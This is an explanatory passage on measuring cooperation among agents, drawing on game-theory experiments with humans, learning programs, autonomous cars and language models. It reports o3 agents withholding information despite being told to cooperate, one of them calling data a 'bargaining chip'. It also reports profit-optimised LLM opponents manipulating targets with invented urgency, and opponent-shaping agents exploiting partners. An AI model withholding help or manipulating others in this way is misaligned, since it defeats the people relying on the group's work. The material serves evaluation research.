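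Those games were symmetric, so taking turns was both fair and efficient. Romero and Zhang studied what happens when one player has more to gain. They had 144 students at the University of Arizona play five repeated games each, with a new partner for each game and a 99% chance of continuing after every round. One player got 10 points when the pair coordinated on their preferred outcome. The other got between 10 and 50 points for theirs, depending on the game. Whoever conceded got nothing, and each player lost a point if they failed to coordinate.

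When the favourites are worth 20 and 10, the players could always choose the one worth 20, which gives the highest total. They could also alternate, which gives them equal opportunities, or choose the 10-point favourite twice as often as the other, which gives them equal payoffs. Among pairs playing their first game, 58% settled on a shared principle when the favourites were worth the same, but only 25% did when one was worth five times as much. Across all the unequal games, 23% of pairs ended up alternating, 18% equalised their payoffs and 5% maximised the total.

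Unequal games are easier than the equal game for two full altruists, because one outcome has the highest total instead of two tying for it. They should choose that outcome every time, but the players hardly ever did, seemingly because of their ideas of fairness, which an altruism weight doesn't capture. In one pair, with favourites worth 20 and 10, one player kept alternating while the other kept trying to equalise their payoffs, and they averaged 4.5 points each per round. Equal payoffs would have given them 6.7 each, and alternating would have given them 10 and 5, so both lost by holding out for their own idea of a fair division. The player who alternated wrote afterwards of being willing to go back and forth even when the other earned more.

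The principle a pair adopted depended partly on the games it had already played. In half the groups the games began equal and became steadily less equal, and in the other half they began very unequal. Groups that began with equal games alternated in 34% of the unequal games. The other groups alternated in only 12% and more often equalised payoffs. A convention that players learn in one game can evidently carry over to the next, even when it no longer treats both players alike.

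Even kind players also find it hard to take turns when they don't know what their partner wants. In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) had pairs at Caltech play 40 rounds of a game in which a match paid 15 to one player and 9 to the other. When players could see both sets of payoffs, 40% of pairs ended up alternating, 30% settled on the same match every time, possibly because one player had insisted on it, and 30% did neither. When players saw only their own payoffs, 29% of pairs alternated. In an unequal version of the game, hiding the partner's payoffs reduced alternation from 40% of pairs to 5%.

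Arifovic and Ledyard also simulated the game with simple learning programs, which keep a stock of plans and gradually replace those that would have earned less. Only 5% of pairs learned to alternate when neither program started with a turn-taking plan, compared with 91% when one did and 61% when both did. Each turn-taking plan began with the program's own preferred option and conceded in the next round. Two programs with such plans therefore clashed, then both conceded, and repeated this until one happened to deviate from the pattern.

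## Testing whether a joint failure comes from unwillingness or inability

Two agents that do badly together may have refused to help each other, or they may have tried to help but failed to coordinate. The joint-welfare score can be equally low in both cases, but the remedies differ. Paying agents to share information, for example, does little good if they already share it but forget to ask for what they need.

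An evaluator can separate unwillingness from inability by letting a simple program take over one side of the exchange between agents. Suppose each agent needs information that the others hold, so the agents have to ask for information and answer each other's requests. If the group still does badly when the program does all the asking, the agents are probably not answering. If the group still does badly when the program does all the answering, the agents are probably asking for too little or failing to use what they get.

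### A game in which helping is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ran this test on eight language models. In each game, ten copies of one model work at an imaginary company for twenty rounds. They start with different shares of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks. Each task needs four particular pieces and earns $10,000 when the agent submits it. A public directory shows which agents hold which pieces. Messages are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

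Sending a piece costs nothing and may earn someone else money, so an agent with any positive altruism weight (α) should send it. Even a selfish agent has no reason to refuse unless it hopes to get something in exchange. The agents also have little to coordinate because, unlike the friends choosing a concert, they don't have to pick between two equally good plans. The group does best if each agent asks every holder for every missing piece, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task once it is complete.

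When a program follows this policy for all ten agents, they complete 204 tasks on average, which Yadav and colleagues treat as the ceiling. An agent can ask for pieces in one round and submit the task in the next, so twenty rounds allow ten cycles. Ten agents with two tasks each per cycle should therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. They finish a few more because copies of the pieces spread through the group, so agents have less to ask for.

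The researchers ran each model five times under each of three conditions. In the baseline, the agents do everything themselves. Under auto-request, a program asks the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, and the agents decide whether to answer. Under auto-fulfil, a program truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to ask for. The agents submit their own tasks in all three conditions.

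| Share of the ceiling reached | Baseline | Auto-request | Auto-fulfil |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did no better when a program requested everything its agents needed, but it came close to the maximum when a program gave the answers. It could evidently ask for information and submit tasks, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that its agents were withholding information from each other. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 91% when the program made the requests, so its agents were willing to answer them. Having the program give the answers raised its score only to 80%, which suggests that its main weakness was asking for too little or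 too late. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of inability, since its output nearly tripled when the program made the requests but didn't improve when the program gave the answers. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in all three conditions.

More capable models did not reliably do better. The correlation between the baseline results and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, was 0.16, but eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. All eight date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current models, but an evaluator can run the same test on newer ones.

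### Reasons to doubt that the agents were unwilling

Auto-request doesn't completely isolate the willingness to answer, because the agents still have to submit their own tasks. In that condition o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks it had all the pieces for. It completed 31 tasks per run, so about 73 were ready. Submitting them all would have brought it to 36% of the ceiling, more than twice its actual result but still very low. Withholding therefore probably explains most of o3's shortfall, but not all of it.

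The results for o3-mini are harder to explain by unwillingness. Its output fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling when a program made the requests for the agents, although complete requests should help a willing group and do no harm to an unwilling one. GPT-5-mini's output fell too, by half. In the baseline, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and submitted 95% of the tasks it had ready. Under auto-request, these figures fell to 77% and 61%, while the number of messages per run nearly doubled. The extra messages may have overloaded the agents. If so, the automation caused part of the failure it was meant to diagnose.

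A group can also fail even when its members answer most requests. Under auto-request, o3 answered 62% of them. If a task needs four pieces from other agents and each request has a 62% chance of success, all four arrive in the same round only about one time in seven. Later rounds bring more chances, but a very low total doesn't mean the agents nearly always refused.

Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 of the private notes that the agents wrote before acting for phrases about withholding information, bargaining, or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The rate for o3-mini was 0.1%, so the notes are almost no evidence that it withheld information on purpose. The search was crude, though, because it counted any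 use of the word "leverage". A note about leveraging the public directory would have counted as a sign of defection.

Even with o3's notes, its motive is unclear. An agent that wants the group to earn as much as possible might withhold information because it wrongly expects others to share only in exchange, and a selfish agent with that expectation would do the same. Both are unwilling to send under the behavioural definition, but the first has a cooperative objective and a mistaken strategy. To distinguish them, an evaluator could tell the agents that the others will answer every request whatever happens. The group-minded agent should then start sending, while the selfish one would have no reason to send or withhold.

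### What payments and instructions changed

If agents are unwilling to help, paying them for it should improve their results. If they don't know how to help, clear instructions should improve them. Yadav and colleagues tried both in the original game, without automation. The payment was a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, so even a selfish agent had a reason to share. The instructions were an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could.

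| Tasks completed, out of about 204 | Baseline | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output and made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, as one would expect if o3 had been unwilling to share and Gemini willing. GPT-5-mini fits this pattern less well. It counted as unwilling in the automation test, but it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. However, the protocol doesn't test ability alone. One of its three steps tells agents to send information, so an agent with no preference about sending might have done so because of that instruction.

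The bonus doesn't cleanly isolate motive either. Although sending information now paid every time, o3 answered only 69% of requests, up from 60%. The number of tasks that o3's agents had ready rose from about 77 to 129 per run, and the share of these that they submitted rose from 45% to 77%. These two changes contributed about equally to the improvement, even though the bonus paid nothing for submitting. The bonus may have made the agents more active in general, or made the exchange of information more prominent in the prompt.

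In a third variation, the researchers hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and each agent's record of its own past thoughts. GPT-5-mini completed 49% more tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini completed 25 instead of 12. Seeing a ranking of everyone's revenue may have encouraged these agents to compete, but the researchers removed three things at once, so the cause is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 112 tasks, down from 132, though its results varied widely between runs.

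For someone running such a group, the protocol is the easier remedy to try first. It improved the results of all eight models and requires only a few lines of text.

### Language models in the Battle of the Sexes

The Battle of the Sexes has no requests and answers to automate, but a scripted partner serves a similar purpose.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used this method with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. When both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. When they chose differently, neither earned anything. The scripted partner alternated between the options for ten rounds. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so their choices matched in half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have earned 85. Their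 joint-welfare score was 0.03, about what selfish strangers would get.

No altruism weight α explains GPT-4's choices, because meeting at either option is better than missing at every α. GPT-4 had also detected the partner's pattern, since it could predict the next move correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when the researchers showed it the same game as an outside observer. But it didn't use the prediction when choosing its own move. When the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing, it began to alternate from the fifth round. Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4, and those whose GPT-4 partner predicted first coordinated more often and earned more.

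GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite option because it couldn't use what it knew, though this looked like selfishness. The experiment probably contributed by making GPT-4 answer with a single letter, which left it no room to reason. Current models usually reason before they answer, so the result is mainly a historical example of how easily an observer can mistake inability for unwillingness.

Later experiments in *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) varied the apparent motive by describing each agent in its prompt as either cooperative or selfish. Four models played ten rounds with the same payoffs in five languages, and the agents couldn't exchange messages. Agents with the cooperative persona generally coordinated, while those with the selfish persona coordinated much less and earned low payoffs. The models also differed in how well they learned. Averaged over the personas,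 Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the last round, GPT-4o moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B hardly at all.

These results partly count against the worry that altruists will hinder each other. In theory, altruism barely helps two players who meet once in this game, and with these payoffs it cuts their chance of a mismatch only from 52% to 50%. The cooperative persona reduced mismatches much more than that.

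It is less clear that the personas changed the agents' altruism weights. Even a selfish player who understood the game would rather concede than fail to coordinate. An agent that reads "selfish" in its prompt may instead take the word as a cue to insist on its favourite, and two such agents will always fail to coordinate. The cooperative persona may likewise have worked by making agents flexible, and they had ten rounds to settle on a pattern.

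The worry about altruists is also strongest for agents that always concede, and an agent described as cooperative needn't always concede. A closer test would tell both agents to care only about their partner's points, and compare them with a pair told to maximise the total. If the first pair missed each other more often, mutual deference would be the likely cause. The evaluator could then replace one agent with a script that always goes to the same place. If the remaining agent goes there too, the pair could help but had no way to settle who should give way.

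In a follow-up, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking beforehand helps agents coordinate. They had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick agents exchange one message each before every choice, and compared the results with games played in silence. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch in the first round to moderate coordination by the last. With messages, it improved only slightly and ended with less coordination. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. In Vietnamese, Llama earned at least as much with messages as without, but in English and Arabic it often did slightly better without them. Pairs of selfish agents again earned less.

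The confidence intervals are wide and the researchers describe these results as unstable, so we can't conclude that messages do harm. But messages clearly did not improve results reliably, as theory suggests they should for full altruists. Scripting one side would help here too. If a scripted partner announces its choice and keeps to it, a model that still fails to match is ignoring the message. If the model does match, then models in ordinary games probably have trouble agreeing on a plan.

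### Vehicles that weigh other drivers' delay

A persona is only a word in a prompt, whereas designers of automated vehicles can set the altruism weight directly. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained simulated cars by trial and error with the reward

reward = own reward × cos φ + others' reward × sin φ

The angle φ runs from 0° for a selfish car to 90° for a selfless one. Dividing the weights cos φ and sin φ by their sum converts them to the scale used for the other games, with α = sin φ/(cos φ + sin φ), so a full altruist has an angle of 45°. The conversion is only approximate because the second term adds up the rewards of several other vehicles.

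Toghi and colleagues simulated a car trying to merge from a ramp into a stream of autonomous and human-driven cars. No autonomous car can make enough room by itself. One may have to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it, while others ahead speed up. In the simulations, traffic flowed best and most safely when the weight the autonomous cars gave to other vehicles was somewhere between selfish and selfless. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, also say that neither extreme is best, but they took their weight from the earlier work, so this is not independent confirmation.

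We should expect an intermediate weight if the aim is for every car to make good progress. A selfish car leaves the delay to the car on the ramp out of the total, while a selfless car leaves out its own delay and so has no reason to keep moving except to avoid holding up others. The result therefore doesn't show that very altruistic cars fail to coordinate, since they may just be pursuing an objective that omits their own delay.

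Valiente and colleagues provide a clearer example of inability. They put up to four autonomous cars among simulated human drivers and gave the cars the same altruism weight in every test, but varied how aggressive the human drivers were. Cars that had learned among cautious drivers did worst when they met aggressive ones. The researchers think these cars had learned to rely on human drivers to make room, which aggressive drivers don't do. The cars' objective was the same in both settings, so the failure came from what they had learned. Cars that had practised with moderate drivers, or with a mixture, adapted better. The advantage of altruistic cars over selfish ones was still largest in aggressive traffic.

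Willing and able agents can also fail because other people's reactions cancel out their help. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, Wang, He and Li (2026) modelled a bottleneck where cars enter and leave a motorway close together. Cars passing through can stay in the lane next to the ramps or move over to avoid the entering and leaving traffic. Human drivers choose whichever lane delays them less, while a central controller directs the autonomous cars to minimise total delay. As the share of autonomous cars grows, total delay stays flat over wide ranges and falls only at certain thresholds.

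Suppose that human drivers alone would settle at 60% staying in their lane and 40% moving over, and that the total delay would be lowest if 70% stayed. If autonomous cars make up 20% of this traffic and all of them stay, some human drivers respond by moving over until 60% of all cars are staying again, so the total delay doesn't change. It begins to fall only when autonomous cars make up more than 60% of the traffic, because by then no human drivers are left in the lane to offset them by moving over.

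A trial with too few altruistic cars could therefore find no benefit even if every one of them did what it should. In a simulation, an evaluator can check for this by holding the human drivers' choices fixed. If the autonomous cars had split between the lanes in the same proportions as the human drivers, having them all stay would raise the share of cars staying from 60% to 68% and reduce the total delay.

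## Judging high joint welfare that rests on exploitation

High joint welfare can also be misleading, because a pair can earn almost everything a game offers while one player gets very little of it. This is exploitation if the better-off player gains by using or steering the other's concessions, and the other gets less than they would under an even-handed arrangement.

### A defector who raises the total

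In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector and an unconditional cooperator earn 5 together, one point less than two cooperators. If the temptation payoff is raised from 5 to 7, the cooperator still gets 0, but the pair now earns 7 together, one point more than two cooperators. The joint-welfare score is 1 for exploitation and (6 − 2) ÷ (7 − 2) = 0.8 for mutual cooperation, so exploitation ranks first under the outcome definition.

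Many researchers exclude such games by requiring that twice the reward exceed the sum of the temptation and sucker payoffs. Real situations needn't meet that condition, and a cooperative motive doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation. A full altruist, who weighs both players' payoffs equally, would defect against an unconditional cooperator and leave it with nothing, because it values defecting at ½ × 7 = 3.5 and cooperating at ½ × (3 + 3) = 3. Only an agent with an altruism weight (α) above 4/7 would cooperate. The players can share the joint payoff of 7 evenly by taking turns defecting, which gives each an average of 3.5 per round.

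### A player who never concedes

The Cooperative AI Foundation gives an example from the Battle of the Sexes. One friend prefers Stravinsky and goes to the Stravinsky concert every time. The other learns by trial and error. Going to Bach always earns the learner 0 and going to Stravinsky earns 1, so the learner eventually stops going to Bach. From then on the friends earn a combined 3 per round, the most they can. Taking turns would also earn them 3, but each would average 1.5, instead of one getting 2 and the other 1.

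This is a simple case of opponent shaping, which means choosing a policy for its effect on what the opponent learns, rather than as the best response to the opponent's current policy. The stubborn friend needs some patience. Compared with taking turns, the friend loses 1.5 on average for each missed meeting and gains 0.5 for each round after the learner has given in, so three such rounds make up for one miss.

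Stubbornness doesn't prove selfishness, though. A full altruist values both concerts at 1.5 and might stick to one because that is the quickest way to coordinate with a learner. An evaluator can test for selfishness by raising the learner's payoff at Bach from 2 to 3 before play begins. An agent that understands the game and still insists on Stravinsky must have an α below 1/3.

### How extortion strategies work

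The stubborn friend offers the partner a choice between a small gain and nothing. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can make a similar offer in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where most researchers had assumed it was impossible. With the usual payoffs, their extortion strategies ensure that over a long game

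extortioner's average payoff − 1 = χ × (partner's average payoff − 1)

whatever the partner does. The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is the number of points the extortioner gains above that level for each point the partner gains.

An extortioner only has to remember the previous round. For χ = 3, one suitable strategy is:

| Previous round | Extortioner's gain over 1, minus 3 × partner's gain over 1 | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
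|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The extortioner starts from its own last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and adds the middle column divided by 26. Over a long game these adjustments must average zero, because otherwise its rate of cooperation would rise or fall for ever. So the middle column must also average zero, which is the formula above with χ = 3. Press and Dyson reach the same result with determinants, and call the wider family zero-determinant strategies. Tit-for-tat belongs to this family, with χ = 1 and a divisor of 5.

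If the partner always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The partner then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 per round, and the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. The table compares always cooperating with two other replies to the extortioner.

| Partner cooperates | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff | Joint-welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
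| half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three pairs of payoffs lie on the line that the extortioner enforces, and the partner can only choose how far up it to go. Both payoffs rise together, so the partner's best reply is to go as far up as possible by never defecting. A partner with any altruism weight from 0 to 1 would comply, so we can't infer its motive from its perfect record of cooperation. Press and Dyson also simulated partners that improved their own scores in small steps against an extortioner with χ = 5. All of them ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 while the extortioner scored 3.94.

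A higher extortion factor χ takes more from the partner, but the joint-welfare score barely reflects this and never drops below 0.83. As χ grows, a complying partner's payoff falls towards 1, the level at which the partner no longer has any reason to comply.

A partner that expects the extortioner to respond to resistance can instead refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. At χ = 3, a partner that switches from full cooperation to defection lowers its own payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. That makes sense only if the extortioner notices and becomes less greedy. Resisting is pointless if the extortioner has set its strategy and is no longer watching the game.

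The extortioner has to be committed to its strategy, because against a partner that cooperates unconditionally it would earn more by always defecting (5 instead of 3.73). Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, extends these strategies to all symmetric two-by-two games and to the Battle of the Sexes. He finds that the victim can extort the extortioner in games where a player can guarantee itself more than the lowest payoff that both players can get at once. This is true of Chicken, where yielding guarantees a driver 2 and a crash gives both drivers 0, but not of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

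### Scoring the two players separately

The table scores each player separately. It scores behaviour by the giving-way reading, and the altruism weights are those at which a player would act as it does if it knew how its partner would respond.

| Player | Frequency of cooperation | Altruism weights that fit | Own payoff | Joint-welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector, temptation 7 | 0 | below 4/7 | 7 | 1 |
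| Its partner | 1 | above 1/7 | 0 | 1 |
| Friend who never concedes | 0 | up to 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Learning friend, once trained | 1 | any | 1 | 1 |
| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 0.64 | below 2/5 | 3.73 | 0.91 |
| Its complying partner | 1 | any | 1.91 | 0.91 |

The behavioural definition separates exploiter from exploited in every pair, but only if cooperating means giving way. If it means playing one's part in the joint optimum, insisting on Stravinsky counts as cooperation, and so does defecting at a temptation of 7. The motivational definition separates them poorly, because the same altruism weight often fits both players. For example, two agents with α = 0.3 could fill the two roles in any of the three cases.

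The joint-welfare score is the same for both members of a pair because it measures their combined outcome. Crediting each player with the amount the total would fall if that player alone acted differently can count the same points twice. The total would fall from 3 to 0 if either the stubborn friend or the learner went to Bach while the other still went to Stravinsky. Each friend would then get credit for 3 points, although they earn only 3 between them. In the game with a temptation of 7, this method also credits the defector with a point for exploiting its partner, because the total would fall from 7 to 6 if it cooperated.

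The score also changes with the partner. The extortioner that scores 0.91 with an unconditional cooperator ends up in permanent mutual defection with a copy of itself or with a tit-for-tat player, and scores 0. An evaluator judging a single agent by outcomes therefore needs results with several kinds of partner, including each partner's payoff.

### Measures that reflect the division

Three other measures of welfare depend on how the players divide the total. The minimum is the lower of the two payoffs. The Nash product, from bargaining theory, multiplies the players' gains over a fallback, which is what each would get without an agreement. Each player's fallback here is half the baseline, or 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in the Battle of the Sexes. The equality index used here is the lower payoff divided by the higher.

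| Game | Arrangement | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Nash product | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, temptation 7 | one exploits the other | 7, 0 | 7 | 0 | none: one player is below the fallback | 0 |
| | both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| | they take turns defecting | 3.5, 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 6.25 | 1 |
| Battle of the Sexes | one never concedes | 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
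| | they take turns | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, temptation 5 | extortion, χ = 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 5.64 | 1.91 | 2.48 | 0.51 |
| | both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| | both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three measures rank the even-handed arrangements above exploitation, whereas the sum does so only for extortion, and by a small margin. But the equality index gives mutual defection a perfect score, so it is useless by itself, and the minimum leaves out what the better-off player gets.

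The Nash product has neither fault, and its ranking of arrangements doesn't depend on the players' units. Doubling one player's payoffs doubles the product for every arrangement, so the ranking stays the same, whereas it can change a ranking based on the sum or the minimum. But the product depends on what each player would get without an agreement, so a player who can make that outcome worse for the partner can make a lopsided deal look fair.

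Reporting both payoffs is usually more informative than reporting a single number, but if a single number is necessary, the Nash product seems the best of the four. *SODE* (2026), a study of language-model agents, plots an agent's average payoff against its partner's. A point's distance from mutual cooperation shows how much the pair loses, and its side of the diagonal shows which agent earns more.

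### Does altruistic regret catch exploiters?

Altruistic regret, the measure from *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, counts only how far the partner's payoff falls below what it would get in its worst efficient equilibrium of the one-shot game, so it might seem ideal for detecting exploitation. That benchmark is 1 per round in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

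The defector with an unconditionally cooperating partner fails the test, because the partner gets 0 and the regret grows by 1 each round. The friend who never concedes passes, because missed meetings add to the regret only while the partner is learning. The partner then gets exactly 1 per round and the regret stops growing. The extortioner passes easily, with a regret of −0.91 per round. Even an agent that always defects passes once its partner has learned to defect too. Altruistic regret therefore identifies an exploiter only if the partner ends up with less than it would get in its worst efficient equilibrium.

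The low benchmark makes more sense given that Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, introduced the measure for agents that join a population with unfamiliar conventions. They assume that its members do about as well together as they would in some efficient equilibrium, without assuming which one. A newcomer therefore can't guarantee its partner more than the partner would get in the worst of those equilibria.

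Their proposed newcomer also resembles the stubborn friend. It imitates the population until it has learned enough about its partner, then switches to what they call a coercive strategy and relies on the partner to adapt. The important difference is that they choose this strategy to give an adapting partner, on average, at least about as much as in the first phase, so if the first phase was fair to the partner, the second will be too.

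A stricter test would use the even-handed payoff as the benchmark, 1.5 in the Battle of the Sexes and 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The friend who never concedes would then have a regret of 0.5 per round, and the extortioner one of 1.09. But someone would have to decide what counts as even-handed, and Romero and Zhang's players often disagreed about that when their payoffs were unequal.

### The case for the plain sum

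Defenders of the plain sum can argue that players are free to share the total afterwards. At a temptation of 7, the exploiter could give the cooperator 3.5, leaving both better off than under mutual cooperation. The stubborn friend could give the other player 0.5 per round. On this view, it would be wasteful to choose a smaller total just because of how the game first divides it. The argument doesn't work for the extortioner, who would have to give up 1.09 to bring the partner up to 3 and would keep only 2.64.

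A deeper defence is that welfare matters equally whoever has it, so an impartial judge should prefer payoffs of 7 and 0 to payoffs of 3 and 3. Someone with an equal chance of being either player would expect 3.5 from exploitation and 3 from mutual cooperation. If the same agents meet often and swap roles at random, each will average about 3.5.

These arguments depend on conditions that rarely hold under exploitation. A selfish exploiter has no reason to compensate its partner, and the partner gains nothing from compensation that is never paid. If the exploiter does pay, the payment belongs in the payoffs, where it will also count towards the minimum and the Nash product. And roles don't even out when skill at shaping determines which player gets the better one.

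Impartiality also supports adding up welfare, which may not be the same as adding up points. If the points are money and welfare is the square root of money, exploitation yields a total welfare of √7 ≈ 2.65 and mutual cooperation yields 2√3 ≈ 3.46. The sum of the points can still be the right way to choose between two outcomes when points measure welfare, but it is poor evidence of how an agent will treat its next partner.

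### Learning agents that shape their partners

Stubborn friends and extortioners follow fixed strategies that a person worked out in advance. Programs can also learn to exploit others. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such learner, DUOS. It revises its strategy after each match, using a rule that the researchers trained to maximise its total payoff over its lifetime. During play it sees only its own payoffs and the moves.

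In one experiment, DUOS played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs, against a naive learner, which improves its own payoff as though its partner's strategy were fixed. At first both cooperated in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS 16.4%. These rates imply that DUOS received about 4.4 per round and the naive learner about 0.6, which is less than it would have received from mutual defection. The joint-welfare score was still about 0.75.

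To test whether DUOS was shaping its partner, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated only 14.1% of the time. So the learner's cooperation in the original games depended on how DUOS kept changing its strategy, unlike in Press and Dyson's theory, where one fixed strategy is enough.

DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds. Its training explains much of this, because 40% of the training games were against copies, and in those games the researchers credited both players with their average payoff. An evaluator who had tested DUOS only with copies would have concluded that it almost always cooperates. But in Chicken, DUOS played two other shapers that always drove straight, and it didn't yield either, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the other shapers had learned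 mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners.

Language models can also exploit each other through conversation. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) optimised opponents for profit in four economic games. The opponents mostly invented urgency, appealed to procedure or claimed plausible constraints, and rarely used the tricks that security tests look for, such as hidden instructions. Some of their targets chose options that lost them money when they could easily have avoided a loss. Each message might look harmless, so the target's payoff is a better warning sign than the wording.

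Exploitation can nevertheless be a step towards cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against many random strategies, so that it learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating.

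Agents that trained on a mixture of random strategies and other learners reached cooperation directly. The agents ended up defecting when the researchers told them whom they were facing or removed the random strategies. The last step is fragile, though, because with a different learning algorithm some pairs of extortioners cooperated for a while and then went back to defecting.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to shape one another's learning. In their Chicken game, a player scored 3 for going while the other yielded, 1 for yielding while the other went, 2 if both yielded and −5 if both went and crashed. When two naive learners played, one always ended up going and the other yielding. The roles varied between runs, so both averaged 2.00. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper averaged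 2.98 and the learner 1.01. The total stayed at about 4, and shaping only determined which player got the larger share.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, with a temptation payoff of 4, two naive learners defected and earned 1.00 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10. The joint-welfare score therefore rose from 0 to 0.52, even though the partner's payoff fell by 90%. An evaluator who looked only at that score would have called the shaper an improvement.

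The same technique can help both players. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. A shaper raised both players' average payoff in this game from 1.30 to 3.96. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that LOLA, an early shaping method from 2018, surprised its creators by leading agents to rediscover tit-for-tat.

The shaper's goal matters, but an altruistic goal isn't enough to produce mutual cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to cooperate while its partner, a naive learner, defected. Cooperating gave the shaper a higher reward whatever its partner did, so the partner had no reason to stop exploiting it. When they instead gave the shaper its highest reward for mutual cooperation, both players learned to cooperate.

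### Do people accept extortion?

Press and Dyson's theory predicts that a partner who cares only about payoffs will comply with an extortioner. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* with 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing it was a program. Half the programs were extortionate. The other half were generous, meaning they took the larger loss whenever the pair fell short of mutual cooperation. The students would have earned the most by cooperating fully with either kind.

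The students cooperated 67.7% of the time with generous programs and 34.2% with extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. The extortioners always earned more than their partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners.

The stronger extortioner used a factor of 3. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the payoffs as €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0, so one point was worth ten cents. If the students had complied fully, they would have earned about €0.19 per round and the program €0.37, for a joint-welfare score of 0.91. They actually earned about €0.13 and the program €0.19, for a score of roughly 0.3.

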